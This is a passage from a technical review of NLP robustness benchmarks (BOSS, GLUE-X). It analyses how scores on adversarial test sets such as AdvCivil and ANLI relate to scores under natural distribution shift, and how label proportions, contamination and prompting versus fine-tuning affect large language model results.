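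A simpler cause, suggested by the published scores, is that the two test sets seem to have very different proportions of toxic comments. Without fine-tuning, T0-3B scored 10.60% on Civil Comments and 80.92% on AdvCivil. LLaMA-7B, prompted with Civil Comments examples, scored 89.70% and 20.17%. On each dataset, the two models' scores add up to about 100%. This would happen if T0-3B called nearly everything toxic, LLaMA-7B called nearly everything benign, and about 10% of Civil Comments and 80% of AdvCivil were toxic.

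With these proportions, a model that knows nothing and flags a share r of all texts at random would score

Civil Comments: 0.1r + 0.9(1 − r) = 0.9 − 0.8r

AdvCivil: 0.8r + 0.2(1 − r) = 0.2 + 0.6r

Eliminating r gives a falling straight line:

AdvCivil = 0.875 − 0.75 × Civil Comments

The last column of the table shows what this line predicts.

| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Predicted for random flagging |
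|---|---|---|---|
| T0-3B, no examples | 10.60 | 80.92 | 79.6 |
| T5-3B, no examples | 21.03 | 75.94 | 71.7 |
| T5-3B, five-shot | 66.08 | 43.01 | 37.9 |
| LLaMA-7B, no examples | 67.72 | 43.70 | 36.7 |
| LLaMA-7B, examples in the prompt | 89.70 | 20.17 | 20.2 |
| Smaller T5, plain fine-tuning | 87.15 | 57.47 | 22.1 |

The first five models are within about 7 points of the line, although they had learned little or nothing about toxicity from Civil Comments. The fine-tuned model is 35 points above the line, so it has learned something, but its 87.15% on Civil Comments is slightly below what a model would get by labelling every comment benign.

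If this reading is right, much of the downward slope comes from a shift in label proportions. A model that initially classifies most comments as toxic scores badly on Civil Comments and well on AdvCivil, and training on Civil Comments reverses both results. Shortcuts and selection may still contribute to the slope among models that have learned the task.

Three checks would separate these causes. The first is to average the accuracy on toxic texts with the accuracy on benign texts. This removes the effect of their proportions, so if the proportions cause the slope, it should largely disappear. The second is to apply the same typos and distractions to a random sample of comments and keep every text whose label still holds, which removes the selection. If accuracy on that sample still falls as training continues, that would support the shortcut explanation. The third is to attack a very different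 model, which would show whether the failures are specific to one family of models.

### What FreeLB's gain on AdvCivil means

FreeLB gained 6.1 points on AdvCivil but did slightly worse than plain fine-tuning on Implicit Hate and ToxiGen. Anyone who had tested only on AdvCivil would have wrongly expected an improvement on hateful tweets.

Even the gain on AdvCivil may have little to do with typos. The table lists six sets of toxicity scores from the BOSS paper, ordered by Civil Comments score.

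| Model | Civil Comments | AdvCivil | Implicit Hate |
|---|---|---|---|
| FreeLB | 85.63 | 63.55 | 62.22 |
| T5-3B, plain fine-tuning | 86.32 | 60.75 | 63.12 |
| Label smoothing | 86.65 | 57.84 | 62.66 |
| Focal loss | 87.10 | 57.72 | 62.29 |
| Plain fine-tuning, first scores | 87.15 | 57.47 | 63.77 |
| Plain fine-tuning, second scores | 88.63 | 50.67 | 62.29 |

Among these models, a higher score on Civil Comments always comes with a lower score on AdvCivil. A line fitted to the five models other than FreeLB has a slope of −4.1 and predicts an AdvCivil score of 63.3% for FreeLB, almost exactly its actual score. FreeLB therefore has no advantage on AdvCivil once its ID score is taken into account.

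A model that flags slightly more comments would produce the same pattern. Suppose it flags 8 more of every 100 toxic comments and 2.5 more of every 100 benign ones. With the proportions estimated above, it loses about 1.5 points on Civil Comments and gains 5.9 on AdvCivil, close to FreeLB's changes of −1.5 and +6.1. This is an inference from six models that differ by only 3 points on the source dataset, and the ensemble method, with 82.99% and 47.02%, doesn't fit the line. Separate accuracies for toxic and benign texts would show whether the explanation is correct.

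The adversarially collected sets mislead in the other direction. FreeLB changed scores by an average of 0.1 points on ANLI, DynaSent and AdvQA, and by 0.9 points on the nine natural shifts. Neither change clearly exceeds chance, but someone who tested only on the adversarial sets would have had no reason to investigate further.

The adversarial and natural results differ more when we compare model sizes. On ANLI, DynaSent and AdvQA, the fine-tuned T5-3B beat the smaller T5 by an average of 6.6 points. On the five natural shifts for the same three tasks, its average lead was 1.5 points. Larger models may be better at the reasoning these adversarial sets require. But a set built from one model's mistakes is also easier for any model that makes different mistakes, so part of the 6.6-point lead could come from how the examples were selected.

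### Studies that measured both on the same models

Gokhale and colleagues asked whether methods designed for OOD generalization also protect against attacks. They compared plain training with four alternatives:

- Adding other training datasets.
- Adding altered copies of the training texts with EDA.
- Debiasing, which uses a model of known shortcuts during training.
- Filtering, which discards the 90% of the training data that simple models find easiest.

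For question answering, they trained BERT on Natural Questions and tested it on six datasets from other sources, including biomedical questions and school textbooks. For the adversarial score, they applied six kinds of automatic edits to the source questions. Both scores are percentages of exactly correct answers.

| Training | Source (ID) | Six other datasets (OOD) | Edited source questions |
|---|---|---|---|
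| Plain | 63.76 | 32.91 | 59.54 |
| More datasets | 65.07 | 42.69 | 60.98 |
| Altered copies | 63.84 | 32.35 | 60.50 |
| Debiasing | 64.58 | 34.34 | 60.58 |
| Filtering | 49.56 | 21.38 | 47.38 |

The adversarial test is a weaker substitute for the OOD test than the correlation of 0.87 across the five rows suggests. Filtering lowered both scores, and without that row the correlation falls to 0.67, on only four points. The adversarial scores are also a poor guide to the size of the OOD gains. Adding more datasets raised scores by 9.8 points on texts from other sources but only 1.4 on edited questions, while adding altered copies raised scores on edited questions and slightly lowered them on texts from other sources.

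The adversarial score follows the ID score much more closely, with a correlation above 0.99. This is unsurprising because the edited questions come from the source dataset, and a model that can't answer a question in its original form will rarely answer it with typos added.

For NLI, Gokhale and colleagues trained RoBERTa on SNLI. Filtering raised the OOD average from 61.7% to 65.8% but lowered accuracy on edited SNLI texts from 79.7% to 64.3%. The correlation between the two kinds of robustness is −0.88 across all five methods but 0.99 without filtering, so whether they appear to conflict or go together depends on one method. The result is also weak evidence about natural shifts, because the OOD sets were HANS and other challenge sets, and nearly all of filtering's OOD gain came from two of the three parts of HANS.

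Gokhale and colleagues conclude that adversarial robustness is positively correlated with OOD generalization. They calculated it on images of handwritten digits, using training sets of different sizes. More training data improved both scores, so the correlation is weak evidence that one kind of robustness leads to the other.

Yang, Tab and colleagues tested three prompted models in *On Adversarial Robustness and Out-of-Distribution Robustness of Large Language Models* (2024). Their adversarial tests were AdvGLUE++ and PromptRobust, which changes the wording of the instructions and also tests how models cope with noise. Their OOD tests were 300 Flipkart product reviews and 100 medical cases. They ran each model alone and with two methods that clean up or rewrite the input, using two versions of one method for the OOD tests.

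They report a neutral correlation for Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters, a negative one for the 13-billion version and a positive one for Mixtral. Each "correlation" is the slope of a line fitted to a few rescaled scores. The rescaling sets the worst method on each test to 0 and the best to 1, so a 4-point gap on one test can count as much as a 23-point gap on another.

The results are fragile enough that one probable misprint could affect them. For the smaller Llama on the medical cases, the table lists the rewriting method's accuracy as 60% and its recall as 16%. Accuracy and recall are equal in the other entries for that test, so the accuracy was probably 16% too. The unaided model's accuracy of 14% rescales to 0.16 if the rewriting method's accuracy is 60%, and to 0.82 if it is 16%. If the calculation used the printed 60%, the neutral slope could be an artefact of the misprint.

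A comparison between the three unaided models gives a much tidier result:

| Model | PromptRobust | AdvGLUE++ | Flipkart | Medical cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion | 70.7 | 44.1 | 71.3 | 14.0 |
| Llama 2, 13 billion | 77.4 | 50.0 | 75.7 | 21.0 |
| Mixtral | 80.2 | 49.6 | 80.7 | 37.0 |

The models rank in the same order everywhere, apart from a near-tie on AdvGLUE++. This suggests that models that are more robust to adversarial tests also tend to be more robust to natural shifts, although the results within each model show no consistent relation between the two.

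### Separating robustness from general ability

A model that reads better tends to score higher on almost any language test. Suppose that, across many models, the adversarial score and the natural OOD score each have a correlation of 0.9 with the ID score. Even if nothing else connects the two scores, their correlation with each other will be 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. A builder who sees 0.81 might drop the natural test sets, even though the adversarial score adds no information about the natural OOD score beyond what the ID score provides.

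The remedy is to remove the part of each score that the ID score explains. Boglioni, Sgobbi and colleagues (2025), in *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?*, fit a curve f_d that predicts the score on test set d from the ID score. For each saved version t of a model, they calculate the remainder

e_t^d = OOD score_t^d − f_d(ID score_t)

and then correlate the remainders for two test sets. This is a partial correlation. Each remainder is an effective robustness score, so the calculation tests whether a model that does unexpectedly well on one set also does unexpectedly well on the other.

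Boglioni and colleagues fine-tuned OPT and OLMo 2 models on up to 128 examples from SNLI or MNLI and tracked their scores on seven other NLI sets, including ANLI, HANS and PAWS, throughout training. They found no overall pattern in how scores on these sets correlated. Two test sets could have a strong positive partial correlation for one model and a negative one for another, and larger models did not show stronger correlations.

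Their final scores include a clear reversal between ANLI and the science questions in SciTail. Guessing on either test set would give 50%.

| Model and training data | ID | SciTail | ANLI |
|---|---|---|---|
| OPT, 30 billion, MNLI | 89.0 | 74.7 | 53.0 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, MNLI | 87.4 | 53.7 | 68.3 |
| OPT, 30 billion, SNLI | 96.1 | 76.8 | 53.0 |
| OLMo 2, 32 billion, SNLI | 98.0 | 60.7 | 65.4 |

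The ID scores are close, but OLMo 2 is well ahead on the adversarially collected ANLI and well behind on the science texts in SciTail. Someone who chose between these models using ANLI would pick the wrong one for SciTail. The scores vary considerably between the three training runs, and Boglioni and colleagues could not rule out that the models had seen some of the test sets in pretraining. They also computed their correlations across versions of one model during training, which is not quite the same as comparing finished models. Their study is still the most direct evidence against substituting one kind of test for another, because it controls for the ID score.

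A builder can repeat the calculation for finished models, but needs enough of them. With 10 models, a partial correlation must exceed about 0.67 in either direction to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. With 20 models, the threshold falls to about 0.46. Several versions of the same pretrained model provide less evidence than the same number of unrelated models, because they share many of their mistakes.

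Testing more models won't show whether adversarial tests can stand in for natural shifts if the OOD test is artificial too. Deniz and colleagues have run over 120 language models through a platform that scores AdvGLUE and AdvGLUE++ separately from OOD robustness, but the platform's OOD test restyles existing sentences. *aiXamine* (2025), an earlier paper on the same platform, describes word substitutions such as "doth" for "do" and paraphrases in other styles. A correlation between the two scores would therefore only show how performance on two kinds of edited text is related. The platform does provide evidence that adversarial robustness depends on more than general ability. Deniz and colleagues report that training one model to imitate another could reduce its adversarial robustness from 56.9 to 2.6 while preserving much of its apparent capability.

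### When an adversarial score is informative

The adversarial loss can be an upper bound on the loss under a natural shift if the attack covers the changes in that shift. Suppose each new text is a source text x with a change no larger than ε, and has the same label as x. An attack that finds the worst such change to each x produces at least as high a loss as the new text does, so the average loss on the new texts can't exceed the average adversarial loss. Gokhale and colleagues cite a theoretical result of this kind by Yi and colleagues (2021) for distributions within a certain distance of the training data.

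Posts with ordinary spelling mistakes may meet this condition. The guarantee doesn't apply to a shift from image captions to contracts, or from product reviews to tweets, because the new texts aren't edited versions of the old ones. Practical attacks also try only some of the possible edits, so a model that withstands those can still fail on others.

If users have a reason to fool the model, attacks are part of normal use. People misspell insults to get them past filters, so a company that runs a toxicity filter should care directly about results on AdvCivil. To estimate the filter's overall accuracy, it would also need to know how common such comments are. If they make up 5% of the traffic, a model with 90% accuracy on ordinary comments and 57% on disguised ones has an overall accuracy of 0.95 × 90 + 0.05 × 57 = 88.4%.

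Adversarially collected sets can also reveal shortcuts, as AdversarialQA did in the comparison by Štefánik and colleagues. A low score on such a set is therefore a reason to look for a shortcut.

Comparisons between models are safest when neither those models nor their close relatives were used to select the examples. A builder comparing robustness methods can use attacks during development, when labelled texts from new sources are scarce, and keep the natural sets for the final test. If a method improves results on the attack but not on the natural sets, as FreeLB did in toxicity detection, the builder should report the two results separately.

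## Applying the suites to prompted large language models

A researcher who fine-tunes T5 on Amazon reviews and tests it on tweets knows which labelled texts the model learned the task from. A large language model that is prompted to do the task has no single source dataset. It learned from a huge mixture of texts, and often from later training on labelled tasks. Companies rarely publish this training data, which may include the test sets.

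When a model hasn't been fine-tuned on a source dataset, a drop in its score from one dataset to another can't be interpreted in the usual way. Yuan and colleagues tested gpt-3.5-turbo on the question-answering datasets in BOSS without fine-tuning it or giving it any solved examples. Its F1 score was 81.21 on SQuAD and 47.68 on NewsQA. The difference of 33.5 points is slightly larger than the 29.4-point drop for their fine-tuned T5 model, but it may be because NewsQA is harder or because gpt-3.5-turbo saw more of SQuAD during pretraining.

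Later surveys tend to overlook this change. *Robustness in Large Language Models* defines out-of-distribution generalization by comparing the test data with the training data, which outsiders can't do for a closed model. *Risk Taxonomy, Mitigation, and Assessment Benchmarks of Large Language Model Systems* (2024) reports that BOSS revealed positive correlations between ID and OOD performance in large language models, but Yuan and colleagues measured those correlations on fine-tuned T5 and DeBERTa models, and some were negative.

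### The 2023 comparison

Yuan and colleagues compared four ways of using a model. The first is zero-shot prompting, where the prompt contains only an instruction and the test text. The second adds a few labelled examples from the source dataset to the prompt, and the third instead adds examples from the training part of the test dataset. The fourth is full fine-tuning on the source dataset.

They used all three kinds of prompt with Meta's LLaMA-7B and OpenAI's text-davinci-003 and gpt-3.5-turbo. The table compares the small fine-tuned models with the two OpenAI models, which had source examples in their prompts. Each cell gives the score on the source dataset, then the average over the three shifted test sets.

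| Task | Small model, fine-tuned | text-davinci-003 | gpt-3.5-turbo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 90.9 / 57.5 | 84.6 / 73.7 | 87.8 / 72.5 |
| Toxicity | 88.6 / 59.6 | 78.2 / 68.3 | 60.2 / 70.4 |
| NLI | 89.4 / 45.5 | 71.2 / 53.2 | 68.1 / 49.5 |
| Named entities | 79.9 / 54.2 | 48.6 / 48.5 | 40.2 / 43.7 |
| Question answering | 93.1 / 50.8 | 82.3 / 60.6 | 82.8 / 55.1 |

The small fine-tuned models scored higher than the OpenAI models on every source dataset, most clearly on Few-NERD, where they scored 79.89 and gpt-3.5-turbo scored 40.21. The OpenAI models had higher averages on the shifted sets for every task except named entity recognition. On DynaSent, gpt-3.5-turbo scored 77.18 and the fine-tuned model scored 47.38.

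With source examples, text-davinci-003 beat the small models on 9 of the 15 shifted sets, and gpt-3.5-turbo beat them on only 7. These scores only partly support Yuan and colleagues' conclusion that large language models do better on most of the shifted sets. The averages favour gpt-3.5-turbo because it won by 27 to 30 points on DynaSent, AdvCivil and SearchQA.

Selecting hard test sets also helped the OpenAI models, because the selection involved only small fine-tuned models. A fairer comparison would include rejected candidates such as IMDb, where the fine-tuned model left little room for improvement.

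The small models' lead on the source datasets has a similar weakness. Fine-tuning teaches a model where the dataset's annotators drew the line between two labels, but the prompts only listed the options, such as "benign" and "toxic", without defining them. Some of the prompted models' errors may be reasonable answers under another definition. Adding a few examples to the prompt didn't fix this for toxicity, and it lowered gpt-3.5-turbo's accuracy on Civil Comments from 76.10% to 60.16%, far below what a model would probably get by calling every comment benign.

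These results are for models from 2023. The scripts in *ood nlp* call both OpenAI models through the company's API, so repeating the experiment depends on OpenAI still offering them.

### Examples from the source or the target

Putting labelled examples from the test dataset's own training split in the prompt is a form of adaptation. The weights stay the same, but the examples expose the model to the new source's style, topics and labels. This breaks the GLUE-X rule that a model gets no data from the new source before the test. The resulting score measures how well the model uses a few examples from that source, so a researcher should report it separately from the OOD score.

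Ten of the shifted sets have scores for both kinds of example. The other five either have no training part or contain texts too long for several to fit in the prompt. The averages over the ten sets are:

| Model | No examples | Source examples | Target examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B | 34.1 | 37.1 | 37.1 |
| text-davinci-003 | 57.4 | 61.4 | 60.4 |
| gpt-3.5-turbo | 57.1 | 58.6 | 59.7 |

Target examples had no consistent advantage. Most of gpt-3.5-turbo's gain from them came from the two question-answering sets, and without those sets the gain shrinks to 0.2 points.

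A likely reason is that a few examples mainly show the model what the task is, which labels it may use and how to write the answer, and examples from either dataset can do this. Source examples helped text-davinci-003 most on CoNLL and WNUT, by about 10 points each, which fits this explanation because these named-entity tasks require the most complicated answers. The model's training data probably also included plenty of tweets and news already, so three or four more add little. However, Yuan and colleagues published only one score per setting, and a different choice of examples could change some of these results.

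They also concluded that examples in the prompt never help smaller models such as the 3-billion-parameter T5, but the evidence for this looks faulty. That model's scores with and without examples match to two decimal places on all 12 sentiment, toxicity and NLI datasets. As with EDA's toxicity scores, someone may have copied the row, or the examples may not have been in the prompt. The scores differ only on question answering, where the examples lowered F1 by 2 to 12 points.

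### Scores of zero in named entity recognition

T5-3B scored 0 on all four named-entity datasets in every setting except full fine-tuning. T0-3B, a T5 model further trained on many tasks phrased as prompts, also scored 0 on all four when given no examples, and LLaMA-7B never reached 1. Yuan and colleagues don't explain these scores, but the required answer format probably contributed.

The prompt for T0 and T5 consisted of the text and an empty slot after the word "label". It didn't list the entity types or show what an answer should look like. T5-3B scored 46.80 on Few-NERD after full fine-tuning, so it could produce acceptable answers once trained to.

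LLaMA and the OpenAI models had clearer instructions, but they had to write all eight entity types on one line, in a fixed pattern, with "None" for each missing type. The example answer in the prompt separated words with commas, as in "Word6, Word7", which could mean one location with a two-word name or two locations with one-word names. The scoring depends on where each name begins and ends, so even a model that followed the pattern could lose points.

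For classification tasks, a researcher can separate the two problems:

accuracy = share of answers in a valid form × accuracy among valid answers

If 30% of a model's answers are valid and 80% of those are correct, its accuracy is 24%. Reporting only the 24% would make the model look unable to do the task, when it may just need a better prompt. For named entities, the researcher could accept several formats or ask about one entity type at a time.

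### Calibration data as the source

Near-zero scores also appear in a later study, *Evaluating the Generalization Ability of Quantized LLMs* (Liu, Meng and colleagues, 2024), which uses BOSS to study quantization. Quantization stores a model's weights as low-precision whole numbers to save memory. The methods tested need a small sample of text, called calibration data, to limit rounding errors. The study tests what happens when the calibration data come from one dataset and the test data from another.

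They quantized LLaMA2-7B with four methods, to 3 or 4 bits per weight, and used the 16 BOSS datasets for sentiment, toxicity, NLI and question answering. The table shows accuracy on Amazon reviews after 3-bit quantization with GPTQ, one of the four methods.

| Calibration data | No examples in the prompt | Three examples |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | 38.06 | 74.54 |
| DynaSent | 0.38 | 24.86 |
| SemEval | 0.26 | 59.06 |
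| SST | 0.04 | 59.79 |

Guessing among three labels would give about 33%, so a model scoring 0.04% can hardly have been giving valid answers. Three examples raised its accuracy to almost 60%. This supports the suspicion that many very low scores reflect the form of the answer.

Calibrating on Amazon reviews was clearly best here, but matching the calibration data to the test data doesn't always help. On SQuAD, with one example in the prompt, the 3-bit GPTQ model scored 60.76 after calibration on SQuAD and 63.34 after calibration on NewsQA. The choice of calibration data can matter much less at 4 bits. On Amazon reviews, with no examples in the prompt, the 4-bit model scored 70.81% after calibration on Amazon and 72.08% after calibration on SST.

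For the shifted sets, Liu and colleagues took 300 calibration texts from the test data, which could have leaked test items. They evidently removed these texts before testing, because their AdvCivil scores all correspond to whole numbers of correct answers out of 523, the original 823 items minus 300. In several settings the model scored 15.87%, or 83 out of 523. A model that called every comment benign would get this score if 84% of the comments were toxic, which is close to the share estimated earlier from other models' scores.

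This is a sound use of the suite because the researchers know both distributions in the shift they are studying, even though they don't know all of LLaMA2's pretraining data. But the BOSS results don't include the unquantized model, so they can't show how much quantization itself reduced performance.

### Checking for contamination

Contamination means that a model's training data contained test examples, though the term covers several degrees of exposure. The data may include a SQuAD passage from Wikipedia without its questions, or the passage, question and answer together. It may also include a dataset's training split, which teaches the model the labelling rule and quirks without revealing any test item.

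Both suites are exposed to this risk because they consist largely of public datasets. The BOSS repository offers the processed datasets for download, although users must first fill in forms for Implicit Hate and ToxiGen. The forms may protect those two datasets slightly more, unless copies exist elsewhere.

If a model has seen a share c of the test items with their answers, its score is roughly

observed score = c × accuracy on seen items + (1 − c) × accuracy on unseen items

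Suppose the model gets 60% of unseen items right and 95% of seen ones. With c = 20%, its score is 67%. If it scores 75% on an uncontaminated source dataset, the measured drop is 8 points, while the true drop is 15. Contamination of the source dataset makes the drop look too large.

When the training data are open, a researcher can search them for long word sequences from the test set. This finds exact copies but misses paraphrases and translations. It also flags harmless matches, such as a passage that appeared without its questions.

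Researchers have to infer from a closed model's outputs whether it was exposed to the test data in training. They can supply the first half of a test item and check whether the model reproduces the rest word for word. A match is strong evidence of exposure, especially if the text is unusual, but the lack of one shows little, because a model can have memorized the answer without being able to reproduce the question.

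Another check uses the order of the examples. A model trained on the dataset file may assign a higher probability to the published order than to a random one. By chance, the published order would be more probable than all of 99 random orders only 1% of the time. The check requires access to the model's probabilities, and it fails if the developer shuffled the examples before training.

Researchers can also reword the test items. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) reports that paraphrasing benchmark questions significantly lowered models' scores but left their rankings relatively stable. Such a drop shows that a model's score depended on the original wording, but not whether the model had memorized that wording or is sensitive to phrasing in general.

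Many researchers assume a distribution shift without verifying it. In their 2024 study of Llama 2 and Mixtral, Yang and colleagues state that they assume their product reviews and medical cases were out-of-distribution for the models. This is an "assumed shift" in GenBench's terms. GLUE-X had already included the same kind of Flipkart reviews, so the assumption is doubtful for at least the product reviews.

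Deniz and colleagues try to create the shift themselves. Their platform's test uses 9,592 sentences from DecodingTrust, an existing benchmark that restyles SST-2 sentences on the assumption that models have seen text like the originals. The restyled sentences keep their labels, so a model that has memorized an original's label may still benefit. SST-2's development set has only 872 sentences, so the test also contains far fewer independent items than 9,592.

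### Text newer than the training cut-off

Yuan and colleagues argue that the only confirmed shift for large language models is in time, because text written after the developer stopped collecting training data can't have been in that data. They therefore call for new datasets from after the cut-off.

A text written after a model's training cut-off is new to the model, but it may not differ much from the training data. A film review written next month may closely resemble thousands of older ones. To test for a change of topic or genre, a builder still has to choose texts that differ in that way and were written after the cut-off.

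The best way to do this is to repeat the procedure behind an existing dataset, as Miller and colleagues did for SQuAD. The builder collects older and newer texts from the same website, matches their lengths and has the same people label both under the same instructions. Testing an older model as well shows whether the new texts are harder for other reasons. Suppose the scores are:

| Model | Reviews from before the cut-off | Reviews from after the cut-off | Difference |
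|---|---|---|---|
| Prompted model | 88 | 80 | 8 |
| Fine-tuned BERT | 84 | 81 | 3 |

If BERT's pretraining ended before either set of reviews was written, and its fine-tuning data include neither set, contamination can't explain the 3-point difference between its scores on the old and new reviews. The new reviews may just be harder. The prompted model's difference is 5 points larger, either because its training data included some of the old reviews or because language and topics have changed since its cut-off. Testing it on old, unpublished reviews would help to separate these causes, because those reviews date from before the cut-off but weren't in its training data.

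Such tests go out of date quickly, since the next model may have a later training cut-off. The builder therefore has to keep adding texts and should withhold the labels. A model may also have seen the content of a recent post already, because the post quotes an older one or because the company continued training the model after its stated cut-off. If the model can search the web, it can look up even the newest texts unless the researcher turns the search off.

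### What fine-tuning does to a large model

Users can also fine-tune some closed models through an API, which gives them a known source dataset again. In *Improving the OOD Performance of Closed-Source LLMs on NLI*, Stacey, Alazraki and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash on 10,000 SNLI examples. They averaged the results of five training runs and compared them with the results of the same models given only a few examples in the prompt.

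| Model | SNLI (ID) | Hard shifted sets | Other shifted sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini, prompted | 85.02 | 64.75 | 83.03 |
| GPT-4o-mini, fine-tuned | 92.47 | 59.62 | 79.63 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, prompted | 82.39 | 76.85 | 79.15 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash, fine-tuned | 92.61 | 65.90 | 81.38 |

Fine-tuning raised accuracy on the source dataset but lowered it on the hard sets, which include ANLI and WANLI. Stacey and colleagues classed a set as hard if the fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini scored below 70% on it, so the selection may exaggerate that model's loss. Gemini's scores were not used in the selection, and its accuracy still fell by 11 points.

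Forgetting could explain part of this loss. If a model memorized ANLI answers during pretraining, fine-tuning on SNLI might weaken that memory and lower the score without making the model worse at new texts. Other evidence on fine-tuning is also mixed. According to Stacey and colleagues, Mosbach and colleagues (2023) found that larger models generalized better after fine-tuning on 16 examples than when given the same number in the prompt, while Lampinen and colleagues (2025) found fine-tuning less robust on tasks such as reversing a learned relation.

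Changing the training examples recovered some of the loss. Replacing up to 1,500 of the 10,000 examples with ones on which GPT-4o-mini was uncertain raised its average on the hard sets from 59.62% to 61.07%. For Gemini, adding longer and more complex examples that it wrote itself raised the average from 65.90% to 68.72%. Both models still scored lower than they did without fine-tuning. Prompting may therefore work better than fine-tuning for someone who expects difficult new texts.

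Stacey and colleagues also compared the fine-tuned large models with DeBERTa-large, which they trained on all of SNLI, about 55 times as much data:

| Model | SNLI (ID) | ANLI, average of three rounds | WANLI | INLI, implied entailments |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa-large | 93.13 | 43.9 | 61.55 | 45.80 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 92.47 | 59.8 | 60.62 | 61.42 |
| Gemini-2.0-Flash | 92.61 | 66.1 | 62.61 | 58.82 |

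The smaller model still scored highest on the source dataset, but by less than a point. ANLI remained hard for all three, although the large models did much better. On WANLI the models were within 2 points of one another. Disagreement about the labels is a plausible reason for such different models to score about the same, and relabelling a sample would test this. GPT-4o-mini and Gemini-2.0-Flash are no longer current, so newer models may score higher on these sets.

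Stacey and colleagues concede that the large models may have seen some of the test sets. INLI allows a rough check because it dates from 2025, while the tested version of GPT-4o-mini dates from July 2024. The model can't have trained on the published dataset, though some of INLI's texts could be older. GPT-4o-mini leads DeBERTa-large by 15.6 points on INLI's implied entailments, almost the same as its 15.9-point lead on ANLI. A model that answers "entailment" too readily would also do well on the implied entailments, but GPT-4o-mini is 1.7 points ahead on the rest of INLI too. Contamination is therefore unlikely to explain its whole lead on ANLI.

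Because of such results, Stacey and colleagues consider smaller models like RoBERTa and DeBERTa no longer appropriate baselines for robustness research. This makes sense if the goal is the highest score on new texts. But a smaller model with documented training data still has an advantage for studying how training on one dataset affects performance on another, because the researcher can check what texts it was trained on.

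### Uses that remain valid

Yang, Yuan and their colleagues designed GLUE-X and BOSS for classifiers fine-tuned on a known source dataset, and the suites still suit such models. The experiments by O'Brien and colleagues with BERT and T5 are an example. They did not use the training parts of the shifted sets, and each restyled article in their news test has an original counterpart, so they could isolate the effect of writing style.

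Large models with open training data are also suitable. A researcher can search the training data for each test item and report the score with and without the items found there. If the two scores are close, exact copies probably had little effect.

Comparisons between training methods are fairly reliable even when the pretraining data are unknown, as long as every method starts from the same model, because any contamination is then the same at the start. But a method that changes the weights less could preserve more memorized answers, so a researcher who finds a gain on an old public set such as ANLI should check whether it also appears on a set newer than the model.

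The scores of a prompted closed model still show how well it handles these texts. A company could use them to choose between two models for sorting tweets, though testing both on a few hundred recent tweets of its own would be better. The difference between a model's Amazon and SemEval scores does not show how much worse the model would do on unfamiliar text.
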